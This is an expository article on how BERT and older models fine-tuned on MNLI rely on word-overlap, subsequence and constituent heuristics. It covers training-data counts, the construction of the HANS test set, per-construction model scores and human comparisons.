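# Word-overlap and syntactic heuristics in fine-tuned natural language inference models

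## The inference task and the three overlap heuristics

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, or neutral if the premise leaves it open. In 2018 researchers at Google released BERT, a neural language model that set new records on this task and many others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) reported in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that a BERT model with a high score on the standard test usually output "entailment" when the hypothesis reused the words of the premise, whether or not it followed from the premise. They showed this with HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which such shortcuts give the wrong answer half the time. The first findings on the subject date from 2019 and 2020 and concern models that were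 then among the best available but are now several generations old.

### The task and the MNLI corpus

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives the following pairs as illustrations, one for each label. They come from the corpus used to train nearly all the models discussed here on the task.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
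| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The Carrollton pair is neutral because the speaker might rent a flat there. "Entails" has a looser sense here than in logic. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) is an overview of an early competition for entailment systems. Under its definition, a hypothesis is entailed if a person with ordinary language skills and background knowledge would infer that it is most likely true. Later datasets keep roughly that standard, so their labels record ordinary human judgment and contain some noise.

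Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the corpus, Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of English text, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and transcribed telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three sentences: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses, so the label of a training pair reflects the instruction its writer was following. For the development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label among the five became the official one. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of these pairs.

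The training set has 392,702 pairs, drawn from five of the ten genres. The development and test sets have 20,000 pairs each, half from the training genres ("matched") and half from the other five ("mismatched").

Workers wrote every hypothesis while looking at its premise. An obvious way to write one that is definitely correct is to repeat part of the premise in similar words. But workers rarely just deleted words from the premise, and Williams and colleagues found that only 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses were made this way.

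### BERT, fine-tuning and two kinds of accuracy

BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Each list depends on the whole text, both before and after that word or piece. BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, has 12 layers and about 110 million adjustable weights. Both studies by McCoy and colleagues use BERT-base.

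Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network in two stages. They first pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels, using two tasks that don't involve entailment. In one, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and trained the network to predict the originals. In the other, they gave it pairs of passages and trained it to tell whether the second followed the first in the source or came from somewhere else in the corpus.

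The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the pretrained network to one task using labelled examples. For NLI the premise and hypothesis go in as a single sequence, with a marker between them and another marker at the front. After the last layer the front marker has its own list of 768 numbers, *C*, which stands for the pair as a whole. On top of this sits a small classifier: a table of weights, *W*, with one row of 768 for each label. The classifier computes

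probabilities = softmax(*C W*ᵀ)

Each label's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier has 2,304 weights, which start at random values. Fine-tuning adjusts them together with all the pretrained weights of BERT, in three passes over the training data. With the batches of 32 examples that Devlin and colleagues used, this makes about 37,000 small updates on MNLI. Fine-tuning takes a few hours on one graphics processor, so others can repeat it many times.

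On the matched MNLI test set, BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy and BERT-large reached 86.7%. The best of the three baseline models in the original MNLI paper had reached 72.3%, and always giving the most frequent label scores 36.5%.

These are all *in-distribution* accuracies, measured on new examples that people collected in the same way as the training data. *Out-of-distribution* accuracy is accuracy on examples made in some other way. The mismatched half of the MNLI test set is somewhere between the two. Its genres are new, but workers wrote the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions, and BERT-base lost only 1.2 points on it. A change of topic is a mild test if the writing procedure stays the same, because the crowdworkers' habits appear in both the training and the test data, and exploiting them improves a model's accuracy on both. HANS differs more from the training data, since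 its builders generated the sentences from templates. The classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples hardly affect accuracy on MNLI, but they matter a good deal on HANS.

### The three heuristics

In this literature, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that labels a premise-hypothesis pair based on its surface form. The HANS paper by McCoy and colleagues defines three, each an assumption about which hypotheses a premise entails.

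| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Where this is right | Where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words, in any order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
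| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

The heuristics fail in these three cases for different reasons. In the doctor's case, the passive reverses who pays whom, which a reader who ignores word order cannot detect. The words "the actor danced" appear together in their premise, but "the actor" belongs to the phrase "near the actor", and the doctor is the one who dances. "The artist slept" is a clause of its premise, but "if" leaves open whether the artist slept, whereas "before" would imply that the artist did. The premises do not make the hypotheses false, but the hypotheses do not follow from them either. For example, the doctor may also have paid the actor on another occasion.

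The premise is a sequence of words *p*₁ … *p*ₙ and the hypothesis is a sequence of words *h*₁ … *h*ₘ, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

- The lexical overlap heuristic applies if every *h*ⱼ occurs somewhere among *p*₁ … *p*ₙ.
- The subsequence heuristic applies if there is a position *k* such that *h*ⱼ = *p*ₖ₊ⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *m*. (In mathematics a subsequence may have gaps. Here it may not.)
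- The constituent heuristic applies if, in addition, the stretch *p*ₖ₊₁ … *p*ₖ₊ₘ is exactly the set of words under one node of the premise's parse tree, the diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into clauses.

The three heuristics are nested. Every constituent is a subsequence, because a constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise that meets an extra condition. Every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, because an unbroken stretch of the premise contains only words from the premise. The reverse does not hold. "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from its premise but is not an unbroken stretch of it, and "the actor danced" is an unbroken stretch of its premise but not a constituent.

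This affects how to interpret test results. If a model outputs "entailment" for "The artist slept", the error fits all three heuristics, because the pair meets the conditions for each. The same error on "The doctor paid the actor" fits only the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues designed the HANS examples for each broader heuristic so that they did not also fall under a narrower one.

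The three rules, together called the overlap heuristics, can only predict "entailment", and they don't apply to a hypothesis that contains a word missing from the premise, such as "house" in the Carrollton pair. No model could get 84% on MNLI from them alone, so a fine-tuned BERT must have learned much more. The dispute is about what it does when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

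### Word overlap as a deliberate baseline

Long before BERT, people who built entailment systems knew that shared words partly predict entailment, and they openly used this. In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, in which systems labelled text pairs true or false for entailment. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) includes a result for a simple decision tree that used only word overlap. It scored 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the organisers called it a possible "knowledge-poor baseline". Most of the submitted systems, some of which used logical provers, scored between 50% and 60%. In the same volume, Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca proposed another baseline, BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared word sequences. It scored about 50%. The organisers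 told their annotators to avoid a high correlation between overlap and entailment, but the annotators overcorrected, so that among pairs with very high overlap, the non-entailed ones outnumbered the entailed ones.

Jijkoun and de Rijke (2006), in *Recognizing Textual Entailment*, went furthest in studying overlap itself. Their program looked up each word of the hypothesis in the text, added to a score when it found a match, subtracted when it did not, and output "true" if the total passed a threshold. Plain overlap got 54.3%. Weighting rare words more heavily, accepting similar words as matches and adding a crude rule for "not" raised this to 57.3%, close to the best entry in the competition (58.6%). Nearly all of the advantage over chance came from one source of pairs, sentences matched across news reports of the same story, on which plain overlap scored 86%. Without those pairs, the full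 system scored 51.2%, no better than chance. Jijkoun and de Rijke suggested that future editions of the competition probably need not include such easy pairs.

Later challenges went the other way. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues reviewed the first five rounds in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (2009). In the third round's data, entailed pairs had an average overlap of 71% and non-entailed pairs 54%, which they noted made that set potentially easier for systems that take overlap into account. Throughout these years, overlap was a baseline that a more sophisticated system should beat. Reliance on overlap became a fault to diagnose when neural models, which nobody had programmed to use it, seemed to have far surpassed that baseline.

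### Data, behaviour and mechanism

"BERT uses the lexical overlap heuristic" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The term "heuristic" can be shorthand for a fact about the training data, namely that in MNLI a rule that outputs "entailment" for overlapping pairs is right far more often than it is wrong. Anyone can check this by counting, without training a model. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues gave such counts as a reason to expect models to learn the rule. But the counts don't determine what a particular model learns. The 100 fine-tuning runs in *BERTs of a feather* all used the same MNLI pairs but differed widely in how often they wrongly predicted "entailment" for pairs with lexical overlap.

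More often the sentence describes behaviour, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer as the heuristic on pairs where the heuristic fails. Testing this requires such pairs and some evidence that the model does not output "entailment" for everything, which the high MNLI score provides. Observing this behaviour does not establish its cause. The HANS paper names two candidates, the design of the models and the lack of counterexamples in the training set, and allows that both may contribute.

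On the strongest reading, a computation somewhere inside the network checks whether the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, and the result drives the label. Behaviour on HANS cannot establish this, because other computations would produce the same outputs. A network might measure a general similarity of meaning that happens to be insensitive to word order, or it might output "entailment" by default unless it finds some sign against it, such as an unfamiliar word or a stray negation. Either would fail on "The doctor paid the actor" just as the heuristic does, but their outputs would differ from the heuristic's on other examples. If a hypothesis replaced the premise's words with synonyms, for instance, a similarity measure would still favour "entailment", while a strict overlap check would find no matching words. The Decomposable Attention model, one of the four that McCoy and colleagues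 tested, has no information about word order, so it cannot tell a subsequence from a scrambled set of the same words. BERT does receive word positions, so its design does not rule out a subsequence check.

The HANS paper alternates between these readings. Its introduction calls the models' behaviour "consistent with the hypothesis that they have adopted these heuristics", while its abstract describes the results as "suggesting that they have indeed adopted these heuristics". A test of outputs supports the introduction's wording, but if "adopted" means that the network computes overlap, the abstract's claim needs evidence from inside the network.

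## Counts of overlapping sentence pairs in the training data

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs that meet the condition of each overlap heuristic and counted them by label, treating neutral and contradiction together as non-entailment. These counts, in the first three rows of the table, can show whether the heuristics fit the training data. Because the heuristics are nested, subtracting these counts gives the last two rows.

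| Hypothesis | Entailed | Not entailed | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (all words from the premise) | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |
| Subsequence but not constituent | 270 | 14 | 95.1% |
| Lexical overlap but not subsequence | 884 | 189 | 82.4% |

The lexical overlap heuristic is right on 89% of the MNLI training pairs it applies to, and the two narrower heuristics are right on about 95%. For comparison, about a third of all MNLI training pairs are labeled entailment.

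The 2,419 pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of the 392,702 training pairs, and the 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.07%.

Of the 261 counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, 189 have a hypothesis that reorders the premise's words or skips some of them. The heuristic is right on only 82% of pairs of this kind. Only 14 counterexamples have a hypothesis that is a contiguous subsequence of the premise but not a constituent, as in "The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced". If models learn from counterexamples roughly in proportion to their number, they should give up the lexical overlap heuristic more readily than the subsequence and constituent heuristics.

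The counts depend on how the search is done. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. This is nearly three times the earlier figure, but still only 0.19% of the training set. About 85% of the pairs were cases of lexical overlap rather than the narrower kinds. The two criteria sound identical, so the gap probably comes from details such as whether "care" and "care." count as the same word. Williams and colleagues found that workers made 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses just by deleting words. At that rate, the training set would hold about 3,500 such hypotheses, all with full overlap, which also suggests that the first search missed some pairs. A looser search would add entailed pairs as well, so the 727 alone does not show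 whether the 89% is too high or too low.

### What the counterexamples contribute to the loss

Fine-tuning for this task lowers a loss equal to the average of −log *p* over the training pairs, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. McCoy and colleagues argue that when a heuristic is usually right, learning anything better lowers the loss only slightly. Their counts allow a rough estimate of the size of this reduction.

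Take a model that treats all fully overlapping pairs alike, and count neutral and contradiction as one label. The best it can do on these pairs is to give "entailment" a probability of 0.892, its actual share. The loss is then 0.114 on each entailed pair and 2.23 on each counterexample, which makes an average of

0.892 × 0.114 + 0.108 × 2.23 ≈ 0.34

over the 2,419 pairs. Averaged over the whole training set, this comes to 0.34 × 2,419 / 392,702 ≈ 0.002. The loss cannot fall by more than that if the model learns to separate these pairs perfectly. A model that divides its probability evenly among the three labels has a loss of 1.10, some 500 times as much. Even a model that was 99% sure of "entailment" on every fully overlapping pair would add only about 0.003 to the average, and if it got all 261 counterexamples wrong, its training accuracy would drop by less than 0.07 percentage points.

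With batches of 32 pairs, a counterexample appears in about one of every 47 training updates, and an entailed pair with full overlap appears in about one of every six.

This argument is strongest early in training. A confident error produces a high loss on that pair, and once a model has fitted most other pairs, the counterexamples account for more of the remaining loss. Tu and colleagues tracked BERT-base's training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. It fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 passes over the data to come near zero, whereas fine-tuning usually stops after three.

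A model could also lower its loss on the counterexamples without using syntax. A network with 110 million weights might memorise a few hundred pairs or find a second shortcut that covers them.

### Negation in the premise

A model can classify about half of the counterexamples correctly with a second shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care. → I care." A model can learn to output "contradiction" for that pattern and keep outputting "entailment" for other overlapping pairs, without knowing who did what to whom.

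If the negation rule accounts for all 133, only 128 counterexamples remain, about one training pair in 3,000. The lexical overlap heuristic is then right on 94% of the other pairs with full overlap, instead of 89%. (This leaves the entailed count as it is, although some entailed pairs may also have a negation only in the premise.)

The HANS paper does not report how many of the 133 negation cases fall under each heuristic. Only 72 counterexamples are subsequences, so at least 61 of the negation cases must be among the 189 that are not. Removing those 61 raises the lexical overlap heuristic's success rate on non-subsequence pairs from 82% to 87%, and removing all 133 raises it to 94%. The true figure is probably closer to 94%, because a hypothesis formed by deleting "not" from the middle of a premise is usually not a contiguous part of that premise, and so not a subsequence. A negation rule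 may therefore account for most of the 189 counterexamples.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models learn such a rule. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) reports a pilot for HANS that used 88 pairs such as "They heard the miners were prepared to fight. → They heard the miners." The pilot tested five LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, all trained on MNLI. They got between 3% and 24% of the pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. Most of the correct answers were on pairs with a negation in the premise only, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance. → They heard the tapes," where the "no" has nothing to do with whether anyone heard the tapes. After McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%. The pilot did not include BERT, so it shows only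 that some networks learn the rule from MNLI.

The remaining 128 are harder to explain away. McCoy and colleagues print one for each heuristic:

- Lexical overlap: "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".
- Subsequence: a premise about Enron executives who "were free to exercise their stock options" does not entail that they "were free to exercise".
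- Constituent: a premise about a columnist who argued that liberal education reform had been a failure does not entail that it had been one.

Each of these would teach a model something about syntax or about verbs like "argue", but there are very few of them.

### Why crowdworkers produce so few counterexamples

The MNLI instructions make the imbalance likely. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words in entailed hypotheses. An easy way to write a definitely incorrect sentence is to add "not" to the premise, but the hypothesis then usually contains a word that the premise lacks, so the overlap heuristics do not apply. Deleting a "not" does give full overlap, which accounts for the 133 negation cases. A sentence that might be true normally needs new information,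 and so new words.

To write a non-entailed hypothesis with full overlap, without adding or removing negation, a worker would have to rearrange the premise or cut it at an odd place. McCoy and Linzen conjecture that untrained annotators are very unlikely to do this when asked for a contradiction. Because MNLI covers many genres, McCoy and colleagues hypothesise that any crowdsourced NLI corpus would encourage models to learn the heuristics.

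None of these papers observed workers as they wrote, but a later corpus offers indirect support. Lay and expert annotators both wrote test pairs for *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian corpus, and the experts' hypotheses had a higher share of words absent from the premise. The comparison pools all labels, so it shows that experts copied less but not that they wrote more counterexamples.

Workers' effort can't fully explain the correlation. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares the usual writing procedure with two that produce sentence pairs automatically, one by searching for similar sentences and one by translation, so that workers only have to label the pairs. Overlap predicted the label much more strongly in both automatically produced datasets than in the one workers wrote. The third PASCAL challenge did not use MNLI's instructions either, and its entailed pairs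 also had more overlap than its other pairs. A sentence that follows from another is generally about the same people and events, so some correlation with shared words is probably built into the task.

### Overlap in other corpora

Other researchers have measured overlap as a matter of degree, and the result depends on the measure. For the premise "John likes Baltimore a lot" and the hypothesis "John likes Baltimore," the overlap is 100% when measured as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words the sentences share by the number that appear in either, is three out of five, or 60%.

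In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) ranked all of the roughly 550,000 sentence pairs in the SNLI corpus by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses from photo captions, and MNLI's procedure was modelled on SNLI's.

| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
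| 10,000 with most overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with most overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |

High overlap in SNLI thus mainly indicates that a pair is not a contradiction. It is much less useful for telling entailed pairs from neutral ones, and the 51% for entailment is far below MNLI's 89%. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since a short hypothesis copied from a long premise ranks low if the total covers both sentences. Negation is a strong cue in SNLI too. Among the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, 60% of those containing a negation are contradictions and 7.5% are entailments, compared with 58.4% and 20% in the corpus as a whole.

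Some corpus builders have tried to remove the word-overlap cue. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) describes a corpus in which each premise consists of four captions. To get rid of trivial entailments, the builders excluded every hypothesis that shared more than half of its content words with the captions.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) made a more elaborate attempt in *SEA-NLI*, a test set about Southeast Asian cultures. They had GPT-5.2 write the pairs under a prompt that forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, as well as contradictions made by simple negation. They then filtered out pairs that a simple word-based classifier or an existing NLI model could label correctly, and had GPT-5.2 write replacements. Native speakers checked the results.

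Overlap still correlated with the label after filtering. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.41 for entailed pairs, 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Chomphooyod and colleagues also scored a baseline that uses only overlap, predicting "entailment" when it is high, "contradiction" when it is in the middle and "neutral" when it is low. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 54% on the "normal" part of the final set, where guessing would give about 33%. On the "hard" part, made of rewritten pairs, it was 40%. That drop is difficult to interpret because the hard part has an uneven mix of labels, but the filter clearly did little to reduce the baseline's score on the normal part. It also seems that a writer with no reason to save effort still produces some overlap when explicitly told to avoid it.

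### From counts to what a model does

A model need not use every correlation in its training data, and the MNLI counts cover only pairs with full overlap. A model could learn a graded version of the cue from the many thousands of pairs with 60% or 80% overlap, in which case the 0.6% figure greatly understates the amount of relevant data. The cue may also extend to pairs with little overlap, since *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) describes a correlation between low overlap and non-entailment.

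A model's errors are hard to predict from the counts, as two results on ordinary MNLI pairs show. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) splits the MNLI development set into pairs above and below the average Jaccard overlap. On entailed pairs, BERT-base was right 89.9% of the time when overlap was high and 76.0% when it was low, as one would expect if the model used overlap as a sign of entailment. Such a model should also do worse on non-entailed pairs when overlap is high, but BERT-base was right on 85.5% of those with high overlap and 84.6% of those with low overlap.

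*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports results for non-entailed pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis words. Pretrained models fine-tuned on MNLI correctly labelled 93.6% of such pairs from the MNLI development set, but only 56.2% of those from HANS. The paper attributes the gap to constructions in the HANS pairs that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive or adverbs like "probably". Another possibility is that MNLI pairs just short of full overlap often contain one new word, such as "never", that gives the label away. Under either explanation, a model can correctly label most of the overlapping pairs that crowdworkers write and still fail on kinds they almost never write.

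## The HANS test and what four models scored on it

MNLI contains too few counterexamples to show how a model handles them, so McCoy and colleagues generated their own test set, HANS. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, and in every pair all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. A model that always followed the overlap heuristics would score 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other, or 50% overall.

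### Building the pairs

HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. For each heuristic, five templates produce entailed pairs, where it gives the right answer, and five produce non-entailed pairs. A program filled each template 1,000 times with randomly chosen words, which gave 10,000 pairs per heuristic.

The program, *templates.py*, is public. One of its templates for the subsequence heuristic has this form, where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb with its object, if it takes one:

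The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

To make a pair, the program goes through these steps.

1. It picks N₁ from 32 forms, the singular and plural of 16 words for people, such as "banker" and "athlete". Suppose it picks "managers".
2. It picks one of five prepositions, here "behind".
3. It picks N₂ from the same 32 forms, here "scientist".
4. It picks one of 24 verbs. Eight of them, such as "danced", take no object. The other 16 do, so the program also draws a noun for the object. Here it picks "thanked" and "artist".
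5. It copies everything from the second "the" onwards as the hypothesis.

Filling the template gives the premise "The managers behind the scientist thanked the artist" and the hypothesis "The scientist thanked the artist". The managers did the thanking, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The same holds whatever words fill the slots, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. All the verbs are in the past tense, so their form doesn't show whether the managers or the scientist is the subject. HANS uses 1,000 of the template's roughly 2.6 million possible fillings.

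Each of the 30 templates is a grammatical construction, and about half of them come in several versions. The program has 60 numbered patterns in all, 12 of which belong to a single template about relative clauses.

McCoy and colleagues added three controls, each of which closes off another explanation for a model's answers:

- **Plausible pairings.** Any noun in the core vocabulary makes a plausible subject for any verb and a plausible object for any verb that takes one. Otherwise a model could reject "The student read the book → The book read the student" because books don't read, without looking at the premise.
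- **Familiar verbs.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". A model that had only met "believed" before a noun, as in "I believed the man", could hardly be expected to know this. Every verb of this kind therefore appears at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern that HANS needs. Comments in the code put the figure at 100 for several of the word lists.
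- **No narrower heuristic.** No pair also meets the condition of a narrower heuristic, so an error on a lexical overlap pair cannot come from the subsequence or constituent heuristic.

### The four models and their scores

McCoy and colleagues chose three models that differ in how much sentence structure they use, roughly as the three heuristics do. Decomposable Attention matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and has no access to word order, so one would expect it to adopt the lexical overlap heuristic. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads each sentence as a sequence with an LSTM, which might favour the subsequence heuristic. SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases by following a parse tree, which might favour the constituent heuristic. The researchers added BERT because it was among the best models on MNLI at the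 time.

They trained all four on MNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent on the MNLI test set and on the six parts of HANS.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
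| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models output "entailment" for nearly every pair. Averaged over the six parts, the three older models score between 50% and 51% and BERT scores 55%. Random guessing would give similar averages, but unlike these models, it would also get about half of each part right.

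The expected match between models and heuristics did not appear, since every model failed on all three kinds of pair. ESIM has access to word order, but its scores are almost identical to those of Decomposable Attention, so it seems to make little use of word order here. SPINN got 11% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, more than the other two older models, although its design should have made it especially likely to use the constituent heuristic. It also had the lowest score on the entailed constituent pairs, 93%, which suggests that it was slightly less likely than the others to treat a constituent as entailed. Even though McCoy and colleagues gave SPINN correct parse trees for the HANS sentences, it got at least 89% of the non-entailed pairs wrong for each heuristic.

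McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data for these failures. SPINN scored slightly better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention after training on the same pairs, which weakly suggests that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that the other two models did not pick it up. Their argument about BERT is stronger. An earlier study had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires telling the subject from other nouns. Fine-tuning on MNLI probably did not erase this ability, so BERT most likely had information about subjects and objects but had not learned from MNLI that this information matters for inference. The models also did far better on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data.

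### Where BERT departed from the heuristics

BERT averages 12% on non-entailed pairs, but its accuracy varies widely by construction. The last column shows its accuracy on entailed pairs with a similar construction, where HANS includes such pairs.

| Non-entailed construction | Example | BERT | Entailed counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap* | | | |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | – |
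| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 100% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 18% | 99% |
| Nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 77% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 100% |
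| *Subsequence* | | | |
| Verb followed by a clause | The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 2% | – |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 6% | – |
| Relative clause after the subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | 1% | – |
| Participle that looks like the main verb | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | 0% | – |
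| Noun that looks like an object | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors. | 10% | – |
| *Constituent* | | | |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 50% | 100% |
| Clause outside "if" or "unless" | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 0% | 100% |
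| Clause under "said" or "thought" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% | 99% |
| Clauses joined by "or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 1% | – |
| Adverb such as "probably" | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 8% | 100% |

For the clause under "if", the text of the HANS paper gives 49% and its appendix 0.50.

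BERT thus usually, but not always, followed the heuristics. On passives it followed them completely, outputting "entailment" for every pair, whether the hypothesis reversed the roles or kept them. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects comes from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy and colleagues later found that accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0% to 66% over 100 runs.

BERT's 39% on nouns joined by "and", which looks like its best result on lexical overlap, comes partly from a tendency to reject such pairs in general. BERT also rejected 23% of the entailed pairs with "and", such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors → The secretaries saw the actors". It was therefore only 16 percentage points more likely to reject a pair when rejecting it was correct.

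The clauses under "if" are a clearer success. BERT rejected about half of them and almost never rejected the corresponding clauses under "because" or "although", so it must have learned some difference between these words. Learning that difference doesn't require syntax. Decomposable Attention has no word order, yet it got 14% of these pairs right, presumably because words like "unless" make "entailment" less likely. But BERT can't have learned only to reject any pair with "if" or "unless" in the premise, because it would then also have rejected the clause outside the conditional, and it scored 0% on those pairs. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT often rejected "The doctor resigned" and always accepted "The lawyer danced". It seems to have connected "if" with the clause directly after it, which might only require detecting that the two are adjacent.

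A score of 50% could also mean that BERT handled some of the conditional expressions well and others badly. The program fills this template with "if" or "unless" half the time and with "whether or not" or "in case" the other half. The HANS paper does not give separate results for each expression.

### How people did on the same pairs

McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, because a test that people fail is a poor measure of a model's understanding. The sample had 20 pairs from each of 114 fine-grained categories. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten easy control pairs. Five of the controls repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and the other five added a simple negation, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer → The doctor did not see the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues discarded the answers of the 105 workers, out of 200, who got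 any control wrong.

The remaining 95 workers were right 76% of the time. Earlier researchers measured 92% on MNLI pairs with people from the same site, so HANS is harder for ordinary readers than MNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%, so a careful reader with training can recover nearly all the labels.

| | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95 crowdworkers | 75% | 77% |
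| BERT (average of three heuristics) | 97% | 12% |

Someone who judged the pairs by their shared words would do well on entailed pairs and badly on non-entailed ones, as BERT did. The workers made about the same number of errors on both, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that the overlap heuristics are unlikely to explain the human errors. The filter did not create this balance, because a worker who relied entirely on overlap would have passed all ten controls, since the negated sentences contain new words ("did not").

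Guessing also produces balanced errors. A person who knew the answer to half of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest would average 75% on each label. The remaining workers averaged 8.9 seconds per pair, which is not much time for a sentence like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor". The human figures therefore rule out a strong overall lean towards "entailment", but they do not show that the workers analysed every sentence fully.

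There is good evidence that people make the same mistake as the models on at least one construction. *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong analysis at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the reader takes "the deer" as the thing hunted, and then reaches "ran", which has no subject unless the deer is the one running. According to Patson et al. (2009), participants answered questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and "Did the deer run through the woods?". The wrong analysis lingered even after readers had worked out the correct one. Christianson and colleagues concluded that people often settle for a "good enough" interpretation instead of building an ideal structure.

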